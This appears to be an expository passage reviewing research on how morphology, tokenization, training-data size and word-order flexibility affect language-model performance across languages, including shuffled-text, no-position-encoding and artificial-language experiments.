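Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020), in *Morphology Matters*, extended the comparison to 145 Bibles in 92 languages. One of their measures of morphological complexity was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words ("token" here means a running word, not a subword piece). Compare these two sentences:

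- *The dog saw the cat, and the cat saw the dog* has 11 words, of which 5 are different, for a ratio of 0.45.
- Russian *Sobaka uvidela koshku, a koshka uvidela sobaku*, with the same meaning, has 7 words, of which 6 are different, for a ratio of 0.86.

The Russian ratio is higher because "dog" and "cat" each appear in two cases and because Russian has no word for *the* to repeat. The ratio falls as a text gets longer and words recur, so researchers often average it over moving windows of, for example, 500 words.

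The table shows the correlation between surprisal per Bible verse and three such measures for each type of unit the model predicted. Morfessor is a program that searches words for pieces resembling morphemes, their smallest meaningful parts.

| Units | Different words | Type-token ratio | Average word length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Subwords merged by frequency | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
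| Morfessor pieces | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The relation between morphology and difficulty is strong when models use ordinary subword tokens and almost absent when they use characters. For seven languages, including Turkish and Finnish, Park and colleagues could also divide words with hand-built rules, which gave the lowest surprisal of all. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from how the tokenizer splits inflected words. But the models were recurrent networks trained on only about 17,000 verses, so many word forms appeared in their training data once or never. Rare forms are less of a problem for a model trained on billions of words.

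### Three explanations for the gap

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) asked why language models perform differently on agglutinative and fusional languages. They mostly measured performance by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

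The researchers first confirmed that there was a performance gap. Fusional languages did better in a reanalysis of an earlier study of 50 languages, in benchmark scores from multilingual models such as XGLM and Llama 2, and in 1,989 small single-language models covering 252 languages. Among the single-language models, morphological type was still a significant predictor after the researchers accounted for language family, but the test statistic fell from 28.8 to 3.3, so most of the apparent effect of type could equally be an effect of family.

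The first explanation tested was that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. In English, splitting *books* into *book* + *s* matches its morphemes, while *boo* + *ks* does not. MorphScore was built to measure this, using annotated words from 22 languages, half of them agglutinative. A tokenizer scores 1 for a word if it cuts at one chosen morpheme boundary and 0 if it does not, and words it leaves whole are not counted. Scores averaged 66 percent for agglutinative languages and 53 percent for fusional ones, although the explanation implies that agglutinative languages should score lower. MorphScore also had no significant correlation with perplexity.

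The second explanation was that tokenization is less efficient for agglutinative languages. Translations of the same text took 3.5 percent more tokens in these languages, but the number of tokens did not predict perplexity. Arnett and Bergen also used Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the tokenizer's vocabulary. It accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10 percent for morphological type, so it could explain only a small part of the gap.

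The third explanation was that agglutinative languages had less training data than the usual measures suggest. How much text a language has depends on the unit one counts. Park and colleagues give a Turkish Bible verse, *Yuhannanın kardeşi Yakubu kılıçla öldürdü*, whose English version is *And he killed James the brother of John with the sword*. With a full stop at the end, the counts are:

| Unit | Turkish | English |
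|---|---|---|
| Words | 5 | 11 |
| Characters | 42 | 55 |
| Bytes | 50 | 55 |

UTF-8, the standard encoding for storing text, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter but two for letters such as *ş* and *ı*. The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. One tokenizer in Park and colleagues' study cut the Turkish verse into 7 tokens, including the full stop, while a division into morphemes gives 12. A Turkish corpus would therefore contain far more content than an English one with the same number of words, but the difference would be much smaller if they had the same number of bytes.

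Differences in script also make byte counts misleading. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, so *Masha lyubit Vanyu* takes 28 bytes in Cyrillic (13 letters and two spaces), while its English translation, *Masha loves Vanya*, takes 17. The ratio, about 1.65, is the byte premium of Russian relative to English for this sentence. If it held for all text, 10 megabytes of Russian would contain as much as about 6 megabytes of English. Researchers estimate byte premiums from large collections of translations, and for some languages the premium reaches 5.

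The training data for the Goldfish models was scaled by byte premium, so a language with a premium of 3 got 30 megabytes where English got 10. Among these models, average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that unequal amounts of data, when measured properly, explain most of the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages, and that no language is harder to learn because of its morphological type.

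### Objections to that conclusion

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) re-examined each step in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. Their most important objection is that the Goldfish comparison changed several things at once. Compared with the earlier single-language models, the Goldfish models had adjusted amounts of data, but they also had larger vocabularies (50,000 tokens instead of 32,000). The analysis also covered different languages, and only three languages appear in the tests of all three explanations. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap.

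If the two groups really had equal perplexity, a difference this large would turn up in about 8 percent of repetitions, so the p-value is weak evidence for a gap and not evidence that the gap closed. The published test statistic of 1.18 would give a p-value of about 0.24, so either the statistic or the reported p-value is probably a misprint. Four perplexities above 300, three of them in agglutinative languages, also distort the averages. Poelman and colleagues recommend training two models per language that differ only in whether their data was adjusted, then testing whether the gap between the groups shrinks.

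Poelman and colleagues object that MorphScore, a measure of tokenizer alignment, checks only one boundary per word. Turkish *arabaları* consists of *araba* ("car"), plural *-lar* and a further ending *-ı*. The split *araba* + *ları* gets full marks although it misses the second boundary. English *gathered* also gets full marks when split into eight single letters, because one of the splits falls before *-ed*. Poelman and colleagues instead scored all boundaries with F1, which also penalises unnecessary splits. The Goldfish tokenizers scored 56 percent in Hungarian, 47 in Turkish and 25 in Finnish, compared with 40 in English, 28 in Russian and 16 in Portuguese, so neither group was consistently better.

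They also found that the test of tokenization quality had included each measurement three times, which makes a test statistic about √3 times too large. After dividing the published values by √3, the difference in Rényi entropy is still significant (5.2 becomes 3.0), but the 3.5 percent difference in the number of tokens is not (2.5 becomes 1.4).

Their last objection, which applies to the whole line of research, is that perplexity depends on the exact wording of the test text, and a sentence usually has more than one good translation. In their invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, while an English model has 22 on *Do you know how to play chess* and 18 on *Can you play chess*. Which model scores better then depends on the translator. Averaging over thousands of sentences would reduce this problem if translators' choices were random, but not if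 translations into one language are consistently wordier. The differences among the German Bibles suggest that the effect can be large.

These objections weaken both the claim that data size explains the gap and much of the evidence that there is a gap. The benchmark scores of multilingual models do not depend on perplexity, but those models were trained on very unequal amounts of data across languages, and Arnett and Bergen could adjust for this only statistically. The survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) argues that morphology is a much weaker predictor once researchers control for tokenization or the amount of text. Part of its evidence comes from Arnett and Bergen, so that part is open to the same doubts.

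### Counting what can come next

Poelman and colleagues also object to sorting languages into two groups, and propose a graded measure called accessor variety. For each token in a tokenizer's vocabulary, one counts how many different tokens directly follow it within words:

AV(t) = number of different tokens that occur immediately after t

Suppose that in a small Turkish corpus, the token *ev* ("house") is followed by *ler* four times (*evler*, "houses"), *im* twice (*evim*, "my house"), *de* once (*evde*, "in the house") and *den* once (*evden*, "from the house"). Four different tokens follow *ev*, so its accessor variety is 4. If English *house* is followed by *s* all eight times, its accessor variety is 1.

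A second measure, efficiency, shows how evenly the followers are spread. It is their entropy divided by the maximum possible for that number of observations. For *ev*, the entropy is 1.75 bits and the maximum is 3 bits, which would require all eight followers to be different, so the efficiency is 0.58. For *house*, it is 0. The next word is therefore harder for a model to predict after *ev* than after *house*. The type-token ratio does not capture this difference because it ignores which words follow which.

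The researchers averaged these values over the vocabulary for translations of the same parliamentary text. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the moving-average type-token ratio, computed on subword tokens.

| Language | Accessor variety | Efficiency, % | Type-token ratio, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.1 | 15.9 | 31.8 |
| German | 4.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Czech | 4.6 | 30.1 | 43.1 |
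| Lithuanian | 6.3 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Finnish | 7.1 | 36.8 | 45.7 |
| Hungarian | 6.7 | 39.1 | 41.7 |
| Estonian | 6.3 | 40.3 | 43.7 |

The three agglutinative languages have the highest efficiency. Lithuanian counts as fusional, but its efficiency is closer to theirs than to that of English. Treating English and Lithuanian as one type hides most of the variation. Hungarian has a lower type-token ratio than Czech.

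Accessor variety depends on the text and the tokenizer as well as the language. On web text, the English value rises from 2.1 to 5.7. Tatariya and colleagues, who used other tokenizers, report 25 for English, 27 for Hebrew and 42 for Tamil. Values from different studies are therefore not comparable. In Tatariya and colleagues' data, Hebrew is close to English on accessor variety but has the same type-token ratio as Tamil (0.69), so whether Hebrew counts as complex can depend on the measure. They also report that neither kind of measure is a substitute for measuring word order flexibility.

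Poelman and colleagues suggest that perplexity is higher in agglutinative languages because the tokens that follow a given token are more varied and more evenly distributed. This is plausible, but they did not test it against any model's performance.

### Does it matter where the cuts fall?

Comparing words, sentences or tokenizers within one language avoids many of these problems, because family, script and grammar stay the same. However, Başar and Bisazza warn that an uneven mix of morphemes can still skew minimal-pair results in Turkish. A sentence with more morphemes usually has more characters and tokens, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of the three.

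Some words make it possible to separate the effects of morphemes from those of tokens. In the Turkish verse above, the tokenizer kept *öldürdü* ("killed"), which has three morphemes, as a single token, but split *Yuhannanın* ("John's"), which has two morphemes, into two tokens, *Yuhan* and *nanın*, that do not match its morphemes. A study with enough words of both kinds could estimate the two effects independently. The link between token splits and margins on MultiBLiMP suggests that tokens matter, but that analysis did not count morphemes.

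The most direct test of tokenizer alignment is to move the boundaries deliberately. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) compared small translation models for Tagalog whose tokenizers followed either the correct morpheme boundaries or scrambled ones. With medium splitting, the scrambled boundaries did as well or better. With the coarsest splitting, the correct boundaries led by 0.66 points on chrF++, a score for overlap with a reference translation, but this was only a third of the variation between training runs. The paper reports this as a failure to detect a benefit, not as evidence that there is none. The models had fewer than a million parameters outside their vocabularies, so larger ones might behave differently.

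This seems to conflict with the good results that Park and colleagues got from rule-based morphemes. But their methods also changed the number and length of the units, so the improvement may not have come from correct boundaries. Arnett and Bergen cite studies showing benefits in languages such as Latvian and Hebrew, no benefits in Czech or Kazakh, and conflicting results for Korean. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title. A tokenizer's fit to morphemes is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will do in a given language.

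### Reading a table of scores by language

The same feature of a language can worsen perplexity and improve probe accuracy. Varied, unambiguous endings give a model more options when it predicts the next token, but they make case easier to identify once the word is visible. In the probing study by Acs and colleagues, Turkish had one of the highest average scores and German one of the lowest. So even a firm result about perplexity would not show which language should have the higher probe score.

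Comparing probe scores across languages is meaningful only if the probes test the same feature with the same number of values, use training sets of the same size, and follow the same rule about whether test words may appear in training. The sentences should also come from similar kinds of text, and ideally be translations of each other.

Researchers who train their own models can also equalise the training data. Tatariya and colleagues sampled equal numbers of lines rather than tokens, because counting tokens requires a tokenizer, which must first be trained on a sample of text. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026), which covers 18 languages, measured 250,000 English sentences in bytes and scaled the other languages by their byte premiums. Both methods are approximate, because lines can differ in length and a byte premium estimated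 from one kind of text may not fit another.

Researchers can't change the amount of training text or the tokenizer of an existing model such as mBERT, but they can include the amount of text, the number of tokens per word, word frequency and sentence length in a statistical model. This works only where the languages overlap on these variables. If nearly every Turkish target word has three or more tokens and nearly every English one has a single token, no statistical model can separate the effect of splitting from the effect of the language. Statistical adjustment also can't correct scores at the bottom of the scale, like those that Feldman and colleagues obtained for long Turkish words.

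Language family is the hardest factor to control for. All the fusional languages in the MorphScore sample are Indo-European, and European languages also tend to have more text online. Related languages inherit much of their grammar and vocabulary from a common ancestor, so twenty Indo-European languages provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones would. With family added to the statistical model, only differences within families can show an effect of morphology, but many families in these samples contain only one morphological type.

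Pairs of related languages can help, as the comparison of Finnish with Northern Sami did on MultiBLiMP. To test the effect of case, one could compare Russian with Bulgarian, which is also Slavic and written in Cyrillic but has lost case endings on its nouns. The comparison would have to use features that both languages mark, such as number and gender, and models trained on similar amounts of text in each language. The two languages also differ in other ways, so the same contrast would need to appear in several language families before one could attribute it to case.

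## Models trained from scratch with altered word order or position information

Researchers can isolate the effect of case or word order by training two models from scratch that differ in only one respect. For example, they can shuffle the training text, add case endings to English or leave out the position encodings for one of the models. Any difference in scores then comes from that change or from random variation between training runs.

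Altering a finished model is less informative, because the model has learned to rely on its parts as they are. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* gives an example from RoBERTa, an English masked model with almost the same design as BERT. When the researchers replaced its learned position vectors with a standard set of fixed ones, scores on several tasks fell significantly. The fixed vectors also distinguish every position, but the model had learned to use position information in a different form.

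Training from scratch takes a lot of computing power. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained each model on 64 graphics processors for up to three days. Many studies that train models from scratch therefore use English or small models.

### Training on shuffled English

Sinha and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. They trained one on ordinary text and another on sentences whose words they had shuffled so that none kept its place. In a milder version of the shuffling, they kept some neighbouring pairs of words together. As a baseline, they trained a model on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, which also removes information about which words occur in the same sentence.

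They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary English for GLUE tasks and for the paraphrase test PAWS. The fully shuffled model averaged only 3.3 points below the normal one. On PAWS, which is meant to require word order, it scored 89.7 percent and the normal model 94.5 percent. By contrast, a model trained on ordinary text without position encodings scored 57.2 percent on PAWS, about the same as an untrained network.

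Fine-tuning could have taught the model trained on shuffled text what it needed to know about word order. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning data too, accuracy fell only slightly on two tasks but noticeably on the others. Some tasks therefore hardly need word order, and for the rest a model can learn enough of it during fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested grammar without fine-tuning the models. The first row of the table shows how often a trained probe linked a word to the right head (the word it depends on). The other rows show how often the model itself gave the correct form of a word a higher probability than the wrong one. All figures are percentages.

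| Test | Ordinary text | Shuffled, some pairs kept | Fully shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax probe | 80.4 | 78.2 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Agreement, Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Agreement, nonsense sentences | 68.7 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| Minimal pairs from templates | 88.1 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

Shuffling with some pairs kept together lowered the syntax probe's score by only 2 points but lowered agreement accuracy on Wikipedia sentences by 30. A researcher who relied on the probe would have concluded that the two models knew almost the same amount of syntax. The random-word baseline was trained on text with no syntax, yet the probe found 74 percent of the links, so much of the score must come from what the probe itself learned from annotated sentences.

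Some trained probes did show a difference between the models. A probe for detecting two swapped neighbouring words scored 81.8 percent on the normal model and 58.4 percent on the fully shuffled one. But a probe for whether the subject is singular or plural scored 85.1 and 83.5 percent, probably because English nouns and verbs show number regardless of word order. The nonsense sentences are not very useful for comparing the models, because even the normal model did poorly on them and its accuracy varied widely between training runs.

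### How word order survives shuffling

*Word Order Does Matter* showed that the shuffled models kept some information about word order. The researchers gave a linear classifier the final hidden states of two words from an ordinary sentence and trained it to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, its accuracy was 80 percent for the normal model, 72 percent for the fully shuffled one and 50 percent, or chance, for the one without position encodings. This test does not show whether the shuffled model distinguishes correct English word orders from incorrect ones.

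Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. If a tokenizer cuts *unhappily* into *un*, *happi* and *ly*, the pieces stay next to each other wherever the word ends up. A model can predict a hidden piece more easily by looking at its neighbours, so learning positions improves its predictions. To test this, the researchers trained small models on text shuffled either before or after tokenization. The position vectors retained more order information when the text was shuffled before tokenization.

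Weaker traces remained even when the researchers shuffled the pieces themselves. They attribute these traces to short and long sentences using different words. *Thank*, for example, often occurs in the short sentence *thank you*, so it is likely to be near a sentence boundary even after shuffling. The position vectors showed no pattern when the researchers drew words at random from the whole corpus, but some of the pattern returned when they drew from separate word lists for short and long sentences.

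Short sentences also keep some of their original order by chance. If every word has to move, *Masha lyubit Vanyu* can only become *lyubit Vanyu Masha* or *Vanyu Masha lyubit*. Both keep one pair of adjacent words in order, and both are grammatical Russian. A Russian version of the experiment would therefore corrupt short sentences less than the English one did. Inflected words also tend to split into more pieces, so shuffling before tokenization would preserve more ordered text in Turkish or Finnish. Sinha and colleagues ask whether languages with flexible order or rich morphology would give the same results.

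The small losses on GLUE also depended on the choice of tasks. In *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*, an English reader needs to know who did the explaining to work out who *he* is, and only word order shows that it was Sid. On problems of this kind, the normal model scored 73.5 percent, the fully shuffled model 62.9 percent and the model without position information 63.1 percent. In Russian, case endings would show who explained the theory to whom, so a shuffled Russian model might lose less. On word analogies, which involve little syntax, *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found only slight differences between the shuffled models and the normal one, in both directions.

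### Measuring word order flexibility

In 2024, Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues examined whether inflected languages depend less on position information. They took monolingual BERT-type models, set the position encodings to zero and fine-tuned the models on tasks such as parsing and recognising names. Each task covered 6 to 22 languages. Models for languages with a higher type-token ratio lost a smaller share of their score. Ghosh and colleagues reasoned that these languages have more inflection, and therefore freer word order and less need for position information.

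Tatariya and colleagues object that the type-token ratio says nothing direct about word order. They used measures from Futrell and colleagues based on conditional entropy, the uncertainty about an order x that remains once one knows some facts c about the words:

H(X | C) = −Σ p(c) Σ p(x | c) log₂ p(x | c)

The inner sum runs over the possible orders and the outer one over the possible facts. The result is 0 if the facts always determine the order. Two versions matter here:

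- *Head direction entropy* measures uncertainty about whether a word comes before or after its head, given their grammatical relation and parts of speech.
- *Subject-object order entropy* measures uncertainty about how subject and object are ordered in clauses that have both, given their parts of speech.

Parts of speech matter because many Romance languages put a noun object after the verb but a pronoun object before it. Without part-of-speech information, this fixed rule would look like free variation.

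Two hypothetical languages with ten clauses each can show how the measures differ. Every clause consists of a verb, a subject noun, an object noun and one adjective, which always comes before its noun. In both languages, the subject comes before the object in six clauses and after it in four. The verb always comes last in the first language and between the two nouns in the second.

| | Verb last | Verb in the middle |
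|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 6 SOV, 4 OSV | 6 SVO, 4 OVS |
| Subject-object order entropy | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Head direction entropy | 0 | 0.65 |

The subject-object figure is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits in both languages. In the verb-last language, every noun precedes its verb and every adjective precedes its noun, so the entropy of head direction is 0. In the other language, the subject comes before the verb in six clauses and after it in four, while the object comes after the verb in six and before it in four. The subject-verb and object-verb relations each have an entropy of 0.97 bits, the adjective-noun relation has an entropy of 0, and the average is 0.65.

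The real values that Tatariya and colleagues list also differ sharply between the two measures.

| Language | Head direction entropy | Subject-object order entropy | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Hungarian | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Basque | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Italian | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Hebrew | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

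Like the verb-last language in the example, Tamil varies the order of subject and object but nearly always puts heads last. It has the most flexible subject-object order and the least flexible head direction, both among the seven languages and among all 34 that Futrell and colleagues studied. Turkish marks case and has a high type-token ratio, but its subject-object entropy is close to that of Italian. Hebrew has the same type-token ratio as Tamil but about a quarter of the subject-object entropy.

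These entropies also tend to overstate how free word order is. German usually puts time expressions before place expressions, but the treebanks give both the same label, so their order can look free even when it follows a rule. Futrell and colleagues therefore describe their measures as upper bounds. Small samples make word order look less free, because rare orders may not appear in them. To make languages comparable, the researchers estimated entropy from samples of 1,000 sentences.

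### Training without position encodings

Tatariya and colleagues trained three RoBERTa models for each of the seven languages. In each language, one model used absolute positions, one used relative positions, and one had no position encodings. Each language had 100 million lines of web text, and they kept the other settings as similar as possible.

They then fine-tuned the models to produce syntax trees. The parsing columns below show the percentage of words for which the model found both the right head and the right relation. The last two columns show accuracy on the agreement pairs of MultiBLiMP, which required no fine-tuning.

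| Language | Parsing, relative positions | Parsing, no positions | Agreement, relative positions | Agreement, no positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 62.4 | 16.1 | 96 | 93 |
| Hungarian | 79.3 | 3.6 | 99 | 78 |
| Basque | 84.2 | 9.6 | 92 | 87 |
| Turkish | 68.7 | 26.0 | 89 | 72 |
| Italian | 92.1 | 9.8 | 93 | 74 |
| Hebrew | 84.5 | 7.0 | 73 | 68 |
| English | 86.6 | 13.9 | 90 | 71 |

All seven languages lost most of their parsing accuracy. Accuracy for Basque, which has flexible word order, fell by about 75 points (the paper's discussion gives the drop as 40, which does not match its results table). As a share of the original score, Hungarian lost the most, at 95 percent, and Turkish the least, at 62 percent. Hungarian has much freer subject-object order than Turkish, so this is the opposite of what Ghosh and colleagues' explanation predicts. Tamil, with a loss of 74 percent, fits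 that explanation better. The researchers found no clear relation between the size of the loss and any of their measures.

One reason models still need position information for Basque may be that a long word's stem and endings stay in a fixed order, even though the word itself may appear anywhere in a clause. Tatariya and colleagues point out that their entropies describe word order, whereas the models read subword tokens. Experiments with shuffled RoBERTa models had already shown that order within words is enough to make position encodings useful.

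The agreement results vary more. Without positions, scores fell by only 3 points in Tamil and 5 in Basque, but by 21 in Hungarian. A model can solve many agreement pairs without position information. If a sentence contains *I* and no other possible subject, for example, the right verb form follows from the words alone. How often this happens probably differs between languages. Topic classification was less affected than parsing, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the need for positions depends more on the task than on the language.

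The first of their two main explanations for the earlier correlation is that the models of Ghosh and colleagues had already learned from text with position encodings, and much of that learning remained after the encodings were set to zero. The result therefore shows how well a trained model works without its position encodings, which is different from how much a language depends on position information.

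Second, a language can lose less because its score was lower to begin with. Parsing accuracy without positions is almost the same in English (13.9) and Tamil (16.1), but English falls by 73 points and Tamil by 46, because the Tamil parser was much worse when it had positions. Tatariya and colleagues connect this with inflected languages being harder to model. Treebank size probably matters too, since the Tamil parser had 400 training sentences and the English one 12,544. Basque has almost the same type-token ratio as Tamil but 5,396 training sentences, and it loses as much as English.

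The models without position information may have been at an unfair disadvantage. None of them learned to predict its training language well, and the researchers used settings that probably suited models with position information better, without searching for alternatives. Sinha and colleagues had the same difficulty with RoBERTa, so poor settings may not be the whole explanation. The comparison is still good evidence that models need position information even for languages with flexible word order, but small differences between languages may reflect how badly each training run went.

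Relative positions gave the best parsing results in all seven languages. Their advantage over absolute positions was 14.8 points in Tamil and 1.5 in Basque. It was 7.8 points in English and 12.6 in Hebrew, but the absolute-position models for those two languages had failed to train properly. Each model was also trained on only one language. *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression* (Ravishankar and Søgaard, 2021) found that more complex position encodings made it harder for a multilingual model to align its languages, so the best choice for Tamil alone may not be the best for a model that covers a hundred languages.

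### English with case endings and free word order

Researchers can vary case and word order separately in altered versions of English. Ravfogel and colleagues rewrote about 35,000 English sentences, mostly from newspapers, in each of the six orders of subject, object and verb. In a seventh, flexible version, they chose one of the six orders at random for each sentence. They trained LSTMs to predict whether the subject and object of a missing verb were singular or plural.

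They also added endings to the nouns. In the clearest system, *broker* became *brokerkar* as a subject and *brokerkin* as an object, and plurals took two other endings. A second system had some syncretism, with *-kar* marking both singular subjects and plural objects, as in Basque. A third marked only number, so subjects and objects looked alike. The table gives accuracy in percent for flexible order and for fixed object-verb-subject order.

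| Endings | Flexible, subject | Flexible, object | OVS, subject | OVS, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 88.6 | 74.1 | 95.7 | 83.7 |
| Number only | 96.0 | 86.1 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| Case with syncretism | 99.3 | 93.6 | 99.4 | 97.8 |
| Case without syncretism | 99.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 98.6 |

Adding case endings helped a great deal, but partly because the new endings show number, which the model had to predict, more clearly than English does. Comparing the second and last rows isolates the effect of case, since they differ only in whether the endings distinguish subjects from objects. That distinction raised object accuracy by 12.6 points when word order was flexible, but by only 1.8 when it was fixed, because position then already showed which noun was the object. This is direct evidence that a model can use case endings to make up for missing information about order.

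The flexible version without case was hard partly because some of its sentences were ambiguous. If the subject, verb and object of *the lawyer saw the doctor* can appear in any order, no reader can tell who saw whom. Low accuracy on this version therefore does not reveal a preference in the model. The six word orders were also equally likely, unlike in Russian.

Ravfogel and colleagues did find a preference in another experiment. They trained LSTMs on subject-object-verb English but removed every sentence with an object, so the remaining sentences fit both the rule that the subject is the first noun phrase and the rule that it is the one nearest the verb. On test sentences with an object, the models predicted the subject's number correctly 93 percent of the time when subject and object had the same number. Accuracy fell to 60 percent when the numbers differed, so the models had often treated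 the nearest noun as the subject. LSTMs may favour recent words because they read one word after another. A Transformer can use distant words directly and might not share this preference.

*Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) summarises later work that applied the same idea to other models. Bisazza and colleagues (2021) varied case and word order in English and found that flexible-order versions were harder to translate when training data was scarce. Xu and colleagues (2026) made English and Japanese less consistent in whether heads come first or last. Models learned these versions more slowly but reached a similar level. Results from altered English may not hold for other languages. GPT-2 models had predicted English less well when its hierarchical structure was disrupted, but Ziv and colleagues (2026) found that this did not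 generalise across nine diverse languages.

### Invented languages and real ones

Arzt and colleagues generated 192 languages from an artificial grammar with 50,000 invented words. The languages combine the six orders of subject, object and verb with five two-way choices, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns, but otherwise follow the same grammar with the same probabilities. A language is left-branching if dependents come before their heads, as in Japanese, and right-branching if heads come first, as they mostly do in English.

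The researchers trained small GPT-2-type models on 5 or 10 megabytes of each language and measured perplexity. The models did better on left-branching languages. The position of the relative clause made the largest difference, with perplexity 4 to 7 points lower when the clause came before its noun. But real languages that put the relative clause after the noun outnumber the others by about four to one.

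Preferences for the order of subject, object and verb were unstable. With 5 megabytes, subject-object-verb languages were easiest on average and verb-subject-object languages hardest. With 10 megabytes, the three orders with the verb before the subject were easiest and subject-verb-object was hardest. The preference for left-branching could also depend on the stage of training. In languages with the subject before the verb, right-branching versions were easier at first, but left-branching versions became easier within the first 100 training steps.

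Arzt and colleagues compared these results with real languages using the single-language Goldfish models, which have a similar design. The table gives the median bits per English character (lower is better) for the same 68 languages at each amount of training text.

| Usual order | Languages | 5 MB | 10 MB | 100 MB | 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object | 32 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
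| Subject-object-verb | 22 | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| Verb-subject-object | 3 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.64 | 1.42 |
| No dominant order | 11 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

When models were trained on little text, a language's usual word order made almost no difference. With a gigabyte, models needed about 10 percent more bits for subject-object-verb languages than for subject-verb-object ones. Similar models showed the opposite pattern in artificial languages, so the researchers conclude that the advantage of subject-verb-object languages comes from the training data, not the architecture.

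There is fairly good evidence that the architecture does not favour subject-verb-object order, but it is less certain why models do better on real languages with that order. Sentences in the invented languages have no meaning, so a model cannot learn from them that people eat apples and not the reverse. The invented languages also had at most 10 megabytes of text, and the advantage in real languages appears only with more. Arzt and colleagues controlled for morphological complexity, a language's level of digital resources and the share of web text in its training data, and the advantage still grew with the amount of text. Resource level explained about a fifth of that growth. They suspect that text quality matters, but they had no direct measure of it.

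Results from multilingual models partly support an explanation based on training data. Subject-verb-object languages again had the advantage in mGPT and XGLM. In BLOOM they did worse than subject-object-verb languages, and most of BLOOM's subject-verb-object languages are Niger-Congo languages with very little training text.

The eleven languages with no dominant order did almost as well as the subject-verb-object group at every size, so flexible word order does not seem to make text much harder for these models to predict. But the grouping is crude: its source database lists Russian as subject-verb-object and Belarusian as having no dominant order, although Arzt and colleagues note that the two are about equally flexible in treebanks.
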